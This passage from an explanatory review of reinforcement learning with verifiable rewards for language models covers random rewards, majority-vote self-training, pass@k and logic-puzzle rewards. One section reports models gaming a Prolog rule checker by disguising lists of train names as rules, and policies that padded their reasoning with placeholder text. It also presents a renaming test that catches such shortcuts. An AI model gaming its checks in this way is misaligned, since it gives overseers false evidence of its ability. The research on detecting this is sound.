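| Contamination | No gains | Roughly true of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025 and generated arithmetic, but not of OLMo-2 |
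| Model strength | Gains if the model already solves most of them | Not tested on Qwen2.5-Math-7B; OLMo-2 gained from a start of 13.5% |

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the OLMo-2 results in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained saved checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model on newly generated word problems. At the end of ordinary pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards added 79.5 percentage points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. OLMo-2's developers then continued pretraining on a more selective mixture of text. After the first 5 billion tokens, the model solved 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

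Contamination can't explain gains on new problems, and a model that fails 86% of the time isn't strong. Mao and colleagues also trained both checkpoints on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. When the rollouts came from the later checkpoint, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9, so rollout quality can't be the whole explanation either.

In another test, they replaced every question with random tokens. When the prompt still asked for a worked solution to a math problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without that instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. A policy that improves without training on real questions is probably strengthening a way of answering that it already has. This supports the habit explanation but doesn't show that clipping strengthens the habit.

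The effect is also erratic. Four of the eight runs produced nearly all of the 26.8-point average gain, and across twelve checkpoints from this stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

The evidence does not yet include a test of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on fresh problems that are about as easy for it as MATH-500. Contamination predicts no gain on such problems, while the other two explanations predict one. Shao and colleagues report that the untrained model stays accurate when the numbers in benchmark problems change, which hints that memorization is not the whole explanation. For now, contamination probably accounts for part of Qwen's large gain on MATH-500, but not for the effect in general.

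### Using the majority answer as the label

Majority-vote rewards need no reference answers, but they still contain information about correctness, because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single sample. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains on the test questions. It samples many answers to each question from the current policy, treats the most common one as the label and rewards the rollouts that match it. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, though the model had probably seen some of those problems. When Shao and colleagues tried the method on ten models, it worked consistently on the Qwen models and seldom on the others.

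At the start of training, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer still correctly receives a 0 if it differs from a wrong label. Suppose the policy samples sixteen answers to a hard problem and all are wrong, with two that agree and fourteen that are all different. The shared answer becomes the label, so the two matching rollouts wrongly receive a 1. The other fourteen correctly receive a 0, so 87.5% of the rewards are right. If 37% of problems have correct labels, which make all their rewards correct, and the rest look like this one, the overall share is 0.37 × 100% + 0.63 × 87.5%, or about 92%.

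That figure makes the training signal look better than it is. In the example, GRPO gives each of the two matching rollouts an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so it reinforces only a wrong answer.

### Why longer training collapses

When the label is wrong, every rollout that matches it and every correct rollout gets the wrong reward. If these make up shares m and c of the group, the share of right rewards is 1 − m − c. Early in training, answers to hard problems are scattered, so both shares are small. Training then concentrates the answers. Once 60% of the rollouts give the wrong majority answer and 30% give the correct one, only 10% of the rewards are right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop, in which each update makes the popular answer more popular and the next label harder to overturn.

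Gupta and Joshi report a majority-vote run in which the rewards kept rising, although the share of them that were right dropped from roughly 80% to 48% in some 260 steps. In the same study, every reward that came from the model itself led to collapse by roughly 1,000 steps when the training set was large. In another study, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that small datasets prevent the collapse, which may be why training on a short test works.

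Average accuracy can hide the early damage. If a policy's success rate rises from 60% to 100% on one problem and falls from 30% to 0% on another, its average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%. One study pooled results from three models and found that they stopped solving 21.6% of problems and started solving 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

Self-certainty rewards, which score how confidently a model predicts its own text, have a similar weakness. In one comparison, the policy exploited a frozen scorer near step 100, but did not exploit a scorer that changed with the policy during the 150 steps of training. Self-certainty training also collapsed in longer runs in other experiments.

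### Adding a little outside checking

Majority voting can't correct a mistake that a policy makes consistently, but a small amount of outside evidence can. Gupta and Joshi review a method that translates the majority answer into a formal statement and tests a proof of it with Lean, a proof-checking program. A model trained with this check averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on correct answers, and two other models also matched their results from training on correct answers. But the check's precision was only 84.5%, and a proof can be valid even when the formal statement misrepresents the original problem.

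Adding correct labels for 20% of the problems also prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose the problems deliberately rather than at random. A tool-based verifier with a precision of only 25% to 39% improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark when its verdicts were used to weight the votes. Using the same verdicts to discard answers hurt performance.

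### Controls for reward experiments

A gain over the untrained model doesn't show that the reward caused it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% with its default prompt and 68.8% with a prompt of meaningless placeholder Latin, so changing the prompt raised the score almost as much as training on random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 disappears if the untrained model answers without a chat template. The baseline should therefore be the untrained model's best score across several prompts.

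The experiment also needs runs with random and format rewards, which the later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends as standard controls. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did. The 7.7-point difference is a better estimate of what correctness contributed than the full gain. Results with random rewards vary a lot between runs, so one control run is not enough.

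Gupta and Joshi add benchmarks newer than the model, a test for memorized problems and at least one other model family. PURE's and PRIME's gains over the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B are therefore hard to interpret, though comparing two rewards applied to the same starting model is safer. For majority-vote training, researchers should also keep reference answers out of the training and use them to measure how many rewards are correct as it proceeds. They should report which problems the model has learned to solve and which it can no longer solve.

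## Repeated-sampling tests: whether the training adds ability

A higher score after training can mean that the model solves problems it couldn't solve before, or that it more reliably solves problems it already sometimes solved. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two by allowing many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models usually overtook them when both had hundreds. *DeepSeekMath* had reported the same pattern in 2024, but only for one model and two benchmarks.

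### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Drawing k solutions and looking for a correct one gives a very noisy estimate, so Yue and colleagues drew a larger number n, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-sample draws that contain no correct solution. Suppose 2 of 16 samples are correct and k is 8. A draw fails only if both correct samples are among the eight left out, which has a probability of 8/16 × 7/15, or 23%, so pass@8 is 77%. Putting the observed success rate of 2/16 into 1 − (1 − p)⁸ gives only 66%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

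The largest k on each curve equaled n, which was 128 for MATH-500 and 1,024 for AIME 2024. At that k, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise, so one lucky sample can decide it.

### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, the team compared four models (Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) to versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO and an answer reward. They also tested the published Dr. GRPO and DAPO models. Trained and untrained models got the same prompt, without worked examples.

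On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models led at k = 1 but the untrained ones led at large k. On Minerva, which has many physics questions, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. The Dr. GRPO and DAPO models led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 at k = 1 but lost that lead as k grew. Untrained models also overtook trained ones in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

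To see how this develops, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
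| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, pass@256 was less than one point below the untrained model's on Omni-MATH and slightly above it on MATH-500. Of the six training algorithms compared, three ended slightly above the untrained model at k = 256 on the held-out problems, and all six did on MATH-500. The clear decline in pass@256 came later in training. At 128 problems per step, the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times by step 450. Over the last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, so some of the narrowing may come from overtraining on a small set of problems.

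### Two problems, two averages

An example with two problems shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. The first problem is to count the two-digit numbers that contain a 7, which the policy does correctly half the time. The second is to count the five-digit numbers that contain a 7. Adding up the numbers with a 7 in each position requires corrections for numbers with two, three, four or five 7s. Suppose the policy always gets these corrections wrong. Subtracting the numbers without a 7 from the total is much easier (90,000 − 8 × 9⁴ = 37,512), but the policy tries this only 2% of the time.

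Training on problems like the first rewards the policy for adding up groups. Suppose the policy learns to solve the two-digit problem in 95% of attempts, but now tries subtraction on the five-digit problem in only 1 of every 10,000 attempts.

| | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, before training | 50% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Five digits, before training | 2% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| **Average before training** | **26.0%** | **57.3%** | **99.7%** |
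| Two digits, after training | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Five digits, after training | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| **Average after training** | **47.5%** | **50.0%** | **51.3%** |

The untrained policy overtakes the trained one at k = 4. Adding the five-digit problem to the training set would preserve the rare method only if the policy sampled it, and 85% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no correct one (0.98⁸).

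### The case for sharpening

Under the sharpening reading, training concentrates probability on solutions the untrained model could already sample and loses some rarer ones. The crossing curves support this reading, and so does a comparison of which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained one solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the untrained model had solved 19 of them.

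The untrained model sometimes reached its rare correct answers through sound reasoning. For each model, Yue and colleagues read every solution with a correct answer to the GSM8K problems that the model solved less than 5% of the time. The untrained model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with sound reasoning at least once.

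Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above the original model at every k. So the test can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, and reinforcement learning mostly failed to expand it. One possible reason is that GRPO can reinforce only solutions that the policy has sampled.

Another piece of evidence is that the untrained model gave the trained model's solutions low perplexity, meaning that it assigned high probability to their tokens on average. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test used only two problems and a solution can have low perplexity even if it contains a very improbable step. One token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by less than 1%.

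### Possible, affordable and new

"The base model could already do it" can mean three things.

The claim that a solution was already in the base model can mean that the solution had a nonzero probability. This is true of every solution that fits within the length limit, because a language model gives every token some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. No sampling experiment can refute this version of the claim, and we can learn almost nothing about the model's ability from it.

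Ability can also mean that the model could find the solution in a practical number of attempts. Pass@k tests this, with k as the number of attempts allowed. But using pass@k this way also assumes that something can recognize the one correct solution among hundreds. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't check the answers, so a rise in pass@1 can matter a great deal even if pass@1,024 stays the same.

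The last meaning is that the model had already combined the necessary skills in the same way. Pass@k on ordinary models can't show whether it had, because outsiders don't know what the pretraining text contained. Finding out requires experiments in which researchers control what the model has learned.

### Counting only sound reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that lucky guesses inflate the untrained model's scores at large k. Its alternative metric, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same estimator but counts a sample as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct.

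With ordinary pass@k, the curves for Qwen2.5-32B and the DAPO model trained from it crossed as before. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, which is newer than the base model. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, judged each solution three times. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Wen and colleagues report results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice or all three times. In one example, the untrained model treated a rhombus as a square and still reached the right answer, 480.

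The judge could have created part of the gap. It was instructed to treat missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, which would count against a model that writes short but valid solutions. Wen and colleagues checked for such mistakes by reading solutions to problems where the untrained model got a few right answers but the judge accepted none of its reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections. But they concede that the trained model may have learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors.

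However, guessing can't explain every crossing. Yue and colleagues removed the 12 AIME 2024 problems that Qwen2.5-7B could occasionally answer without reasoning, and the curves still crossed on the other 18. Among the hardest remaining problems, they found sound reasoning in five of the six clear cases that the untrained model solved and four of the six that the trained model solved. These counts are small and come from a smaller model, so they don't contradict the judge's results on the 32-billion-parameter models.

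The paper's best evidence against a general sharpening rule comes from programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass the tests by luck. Wen and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which other researchers had made by training that model with reinforcement learning. The trained model had a higher pass@k on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, even at large k. Yue and colleagues had found that the pass@k curves crossed in programming with other models, so the result depends on the starting model and the training recipe. On the second question, reinforcement learning sometimes lets a model solve new problems within a practical number of samples.

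### What the theorem explains

Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only answers can favor sound reasoning. The answer check acts as a noisy test of the reasoning, since sound reasoning gives the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning does so with probability β. The calculation for random errors from the section on answer checkers therefore applies, with α − β in place of J. If α is greater than β, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage in a large group and flawed reasoning has a negative one.

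If the opening stands for all the reasoning in the two-digit problem, these averages are +0.6 and −0.9. They are double the +0.30 and −0.45 from the first section because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.5.

The theorem is compatible with sharpening, because it describes how probability moves from flawed to sound reasoning when the policy already samples both. It also applies to averages, so a particular mistake that nearly always leads to the right answer will still gain probability. Learning stops once every rollout has the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training for 400 steps, the policy answered most training problems correctly almost every time, but for the median problem only about 70% of the right answers had sound reasoning.

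### Longer training and a little teaching

Most runs may be too short to add ability. *ProRL* (2025, "prolonged reinforcement learning") reports gains even on tasks where the starting model fails no matter how many samples it draws. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* suggests that earlier experiments stayed within a single subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the policy had explored much. *ProRL* also acknowledges some loss in pass@k. If its explanation is right, the variety of subjects matters as well as the length of training, since the 450-step run on 2,000 mathematics problems became narrower as it continued.

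A model can fail all 256 attempts at a task before training and still have some chance of solving it. If it succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 97% chance of failing all 256. Training that raises this to a high success rate is still a large practical gain.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests another way to handle groups in which every rollout fails. Across five models, standard training changed average pass@256 by −0.5 points, which looks more like a plateau than a serious loss. The paper's method finds problems that the model solves only after dozens of attempts, or not within 256. It fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then applies GRPO, and repeats the cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the untrained models. The teacher's solutions are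 a small amount of distillation, so this result supports the sharpening account of ordinary training. It also shows that models may need little outside help to get past the limit.

### Tasks with known pretraining

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on generated word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained copies of it with GRPO on problems from different ranges of difficulty. A program compared each solution with the known structure of the problem and accepted it only if every step and the final answer were correct. Guesses, memorized benchmarks and an unreliable judge therefore can't explain the results.

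On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as sharpening predicts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model sometimes solved within 128 attempts, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved. Training on much easier or much harder problems brought no such gains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two camps had been testing different levels of difficulty, which explains the conflict better than the other proposals. The experiment directly shows that training can make more problems solvable within a practical number of attempts. It is weaker evidence about whether training teaches new combinations of steps, because a problem with 15 operations may only need a longer chain of familiar ones.

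The same study found a limit to training with rewards. The training carried over to problems in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, when simple examples in that setting had made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they had made up 0.1% or were absent.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tests more directly whether training produces new combinations of skills. A small model first learned single rules for rewriting symbols, and reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct final results. The trained model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more samples. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions, as in DeepMind's answer filtering, helped at first and then stalled.

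Yuan, Chen and colleagues make the same case in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using a language model and invented functions that transform strings. They conclude that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused 24 of these functions and found that adding reinforcement learning after imitation substantially improved accuracy on deeper compositions.

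*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined the structure of solutions, since longer compositions are not always new ones. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With 3, 5, 9 and 2, for example, (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) joins two separate operations, while 3 + 5 × (9 − 2) nests each operation in the right side of the one before. The trained models produced correct expressions with structures absent from training, although they remained weak on those nested to the right. This is direct evidence of recombination that a pass@k curve would not have provided.

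Models usually learn to combine skills only when their training includes tasks that combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained on single operations on data structures did not learn to chain them reliably. Models trained on chains improved at chaining and mostly kept or improved their skill at single operations. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on separate mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy, but little improvement on problems that required two together.

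### Combining known methods or finding another

Accuracy in *OMEGA* also stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different kind of solution from those in training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the same limit in writing programs that simulate bouncing objects. The trained model could combine skills it had learned separately, perhaps because pieces of code are easy to merge, but it almost never handled motion that required a new principle.

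Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, isolated this limit by controlling which methods a model had learned. They invented an arithmetic with 11 renamed numbers. Some problems require finding the result of a series of operations on a starting number, and others require finding the starting number from the result. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on worked solutions, one to work forward, one to work backward, and one to work in either direction at random. They then used GRPO to train each copy on longer problems.

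The forward-only model leveled off at about 60% accuracy and the backward-only one at about 50%. Neither improved on problems poorly suited to its method or discovered the other method. The model that knew both methods reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which one to use for each problem. Learning to choose correctly is a real improvement in reasoning, but pass@k at large k would probably show little of this gain, since a model that picks a method at random soon picks the right one.

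Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat composition as an improvement of existing methods, while Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill, so much of their disagreement is about what counts as "new". Their experiments agree more than their titles suggest. Reward can teach a model to choose among known methods and to combine them in ways it had rarely or never produced, but these small models did not find a different kind of method. This negative result is also limited to short runs, since Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for at most 1,000 steps, with a KL penalty. The 2026 research results, described in a later section, come from far larger systems, but the pretraining of those systems is not controlled, so the results can't show how much of the novelty came from reinforcement learning.

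## Logic problems: rewarding the answer, the rule or the derivation

A program can generate any number of logic problems along with their answers. Generated problems therefore avoid the memorized test questions and awkwardly formatted reference answers that weaken mathematical training sets. Developers still have to choose whether to reward the answer to a puzzle, a general rule that explains a set of examples, or each step of a deduction, and the choice affects what the policy learns.

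### Knights and knaves

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but then his statement would be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

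In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 of these puzzles, each with three to seven characters. The answer has to identify every character, so a random guess at a seven-character puzzle has a 1 in 128 chance of being right. A fully correct answer earned +2, an answer with any mistake −1.5, and a missing or unreadable answer −2. A format reward added or subtracted 1.

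The team revised the format reward several times because early policies skipped the reasoning, wrote it inside the answer tags, or filled the reasoning section with phrases such as "thinking process here". They tightened the rules until these outputs no longer received the reward.

Average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-character puzzles, larger than any in training, it rose from 1% to 67%. The team also trained a model to imitate its own correct solutions. To test for memorization, they took puzzles the models had trained on and changed one character's statement or the order of the statements. Imitation improved test accuracy only slightly, and the model increasingly failed the altered puzzles. Reinforcement learning improved test accuracy much more, with little sign of memorization.

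Xie and colleagues also report relative gains of 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC, although the training contained no mathematics problems. Qwen models can gain on older mathematics tests even from random rewards, as an earlier section described, and *Logic-RL* doesn't compare its gains with those from a random-reward run.

Other experiments make some transfer from puzzles to mathematics more credible. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), a base model trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles reached 68.4% on MATH-500 and 20.0% on AIME 2024. Its chat version had scored 69.0% and 13.3% without this training, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer questions in the expected form. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) used a harder test, the hard part of a set of olympiad-level problems called OlymMATH. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on puzzles alone, a 7-billion-parameter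 model's pass@32 on this test rose from 16% to 36%.

Transfer in the other direction looks weak. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports about 97% accuracy on a logic test after training on logic problems, but only about 30% after training on mathematics or science.

### Trains and the rule that explains them

Knights and knaves puzzles require deduction, in which the answer follows from the statements. Induction goes from examples to a general rule, and its answers are harder to check. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) uses trains as the examples. Each task describes some trains and their cars and gives each train's direction, and the model must find a rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. A program creates each task by choosing a hidden rule, generating random trains and labeling them with the rule.

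The checker runs the model's rule as a program in the logic language Prolog. The rule passes if it classifies all the eastbound trains in the task as eastbound and none of the westbound ones. Comparing the rule with the hidden one wouldn't be enough, because a rule has many equivalent forms and a different rule may fit the same trains. The paper describes this checker as a "perfect symbolic judge".

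A year later, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, showed how to pass the check without finding a rule. In their smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A genuine rule is:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

The symbol `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and T and C stand for any train and any car. So a train is eastbound if it has a red car. But the checker also accepts this list:

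`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

The list labels both trains correctly but would be useless for a third. Some models wrote such lists openly. Others made them look like rules, for example by calling a train eastbound if it contains car0_1 or any of several other named cars that together cover all the eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed the models to conceal the trick. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asks for an answer of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body", and a list written in that form looks like a rule.

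### Renaming the trains

The fix is to rename every train and car and run the same answer again. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car stays red. The genuine rule still works because it mentions only colors and other properties, while the list fails because train0 no longer exists. Helff and colleagues call an answer a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones. The test needs only the model's final answer, so it also works on closed models whose reasoning is hidden.

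Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A model could still pass the renaming test by listing a full description of each eastbound train, such as "has a short red car in front and a long blue one behind, or has a long green car with a railing, or…", as long as no westbound train fits any of the descriptions. Testing the answer on new trains labeled by the hidden rule would catch this, but it would also reject reasonable rules that differ from the hidden one. That is a serious problem when a task has only a few trains.

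### Which models took the shortcut

Helff and colleagues tested models on 1,000 tasks. The models they classify as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral-3 family, produced no shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, though the last figure is 83 in the paper's table. The final column below is the sum of shortcuts and genuine rules, which is the score the original checker would have reported.

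| Model | Trained with RLVR | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Genuine rules, hardest 250 tasks | Score with the original checker, hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | Presumably | 83 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5-nano | Presumably | 368 | 3% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 13 | 2% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 0 | 7% | 7% |
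| GPT-4o | Presumably not | 0 | 1% | 1% |

On the hardest tasks, the original checker would have ranked the three GPT-5 models in reverse order. GPT-5-nano would have come first with 77%, although it found a genuine rule only 3% of the time.

The evidence linking RLVR to shortcuts is weaker than it looks from these counts. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained its models, so the paper marks their training as presumed, and the models also differ in size, data and ability. The best comparison is between the two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models, whose training is public. OLMo-3 produced no shortcuts, and OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR in the same setup, produced 13.

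AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, from the same research group, covers many more models. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini took no shortcuts and found genuine rules for 81% and 66% of the tasks, respectively. More reasoning doesn't always lead to more shortcuts. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B produced 4 at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high. A Llama model trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions produced 2, so a model may learn to take shortcuts without any reinforcement learning of its own.

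### Two runs that differed only in the checker

The evidence that a checker can cause shortcuts comes from a training experiment by Helff and colleagues. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the renaming check. They scored both models' answers under both checks throughout training.

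In the run with the original check as the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the renaming score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

Group-based training can explain why a policy would learn to write lists. Suppose seven of eight rollouts on a hard task propose wrong rules and the eighth lists the trains. Only the list passes the original check, so GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. On an easy task that all eight rollouts pass, a list has no advantage over a rule. The incentive to write lists is therefore strongest on tasks the policy can't yet solve, and most of the shortcuts in the evaluation were also on harder tasks.

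The experiment had one run per checker, a small model and a single benchmark, so it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere. The access-control experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, described earlier, found a similar pattern in another kind of logic task. The model they trained exploited a second overgenerous checker, of a different design, even more than the one that ignored extra reasons. The repair for the train tasks is already available, since the benchmark's data now include both checkers, according to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the web page for the renaming tool.

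### Checking every deduction

A correct answer to a deduction problem can also rest on bad reasoning. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) checked models' solutions with formal logic and disproved 39.3% of the steps in solutions with correct answers, compared with 52.4% in solutions with wrong answers. Some of these steps may have failed because ordinary sentences were mistranslated into logic, but the 39.3% is high enough that the steps are worth checking.

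One way to check the steps of a derivation is to have the model write its proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, tried this with 7-billion-parameter models, and few of the proofs compiled. Their method, PRoSFI, requires less of the model, which writes each step as a short record containing its conclusion as a logical formula, the earlier statements it depends on and the rule it uses. A separate program does the proving. The whole solution gets one reward, which is 1.0 only if the answer is right and every step passes. A right answer with a failed step gets 0.3, and that lower reward applies to every step in the solution, not only the one that failed.

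Proof-R1 gives each step its own reward. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, use similar records and pass each one to a solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true together. If a step draws conclusion c from statements d₁ to dₙ, the solver receives

d₁ ∧ d₂ ∧ … ∧ dₙ ∧ ¬c

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If the formulas contradict each other, there is no situation in which the statements are true and the conclusion false, so the conclusion follows. If the solver finds such a situation, it has found a counterexample and the step fails.

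Later steps may rely only on the original premises and on conclusions that have passed. A step that cites a rejected conclusion fails too, even if its own logic is sound. The reward for a step has four levels:

| Reward | Result of the checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | The record is not in the required format |
| 0.1 | The format is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from accepted statements |
| 0.3 | The conclusion follows, but the step names the wrong rule or makes no progress |
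| 1.0 | The step passes every check |

A step makes no progress if it repeats an earlier conclusion, restates something it depends on, or is true regardless of the premises. Without a check for this, a policy could collect full rewards for valid but empty steps.

### Credit for the steps behind the answer

Valid steps can still be irrelevant. Proof-R1 therefore starts from the final answer and traces the declared dependencies backward, marking every step on which the answer depends. It then combines two kinds of credit:

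A = 3 · (R − b) + m · Â

R is the step's reward, and b is a running average of recent rewards for steps that use the same rule, kept between 0.3 and 0.7. The average differs by rule because some rules are harder to apply correctly. Â is the solution's advantage in GRPO, based on whether the final answer is right. The number m is 1 if the answer depends on the step and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a problem has five premises:

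1. Ana is a member.
2. Members have a key.
3. Members get a newsletter.
4. Staff have a key.
5. Anyone with a key can open the archive.

The question is whether Ana can open the archive. The policy takes four steps to answer correctly that she can. We assume that b is 0.5 for every rule and that half the rollouts in the group are correct, so Â is +1 for this rollout.

| Step | Conclusion | Depends on | R | 3 · (R − 0.5) | m · Â | Total |
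|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana has a key | 1, 2 | 1.0 | +1.5 | +1 | +2.5 |
| B | Ana gets the newsletter | 1, 3 | 1.0 | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| C | Ana is on the staff | A, 4 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| D | Ana can open the archive | A, 5 | 1.0 | +1.5 | +1 | +2.5 |

Step C is invalid. The solver can find a case where "Ana has a key", "staff have a key" and "Ana is not on the staff" are all true, because Ana has her key as a member. GRPO would give all four steps the same +1 and so make the invalid step more likely, while Proof-R1 discourages that step.

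Step B is valid but irrelevant, so it gets no credit for the answer. A step like B would also get no blame if the answer were wrong. The reason to trace dependencies is that the final result is evidence only about the steps that led to it.

But step B still has a positive total. Because b never exceeds 0.7, a fully valid step always gets at least +0.9 from the solver checks, whether or not the answer needs it. In principle, the policy could earn more by deriving extra facts, but that doesn't seem to have happened. After training with Proof-R1, Qwen2.5-7B's responses averaged 355 tokens, almost exactly the untrained model's length, compared with 836 after GRPO.

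### Accuracy and verified steps

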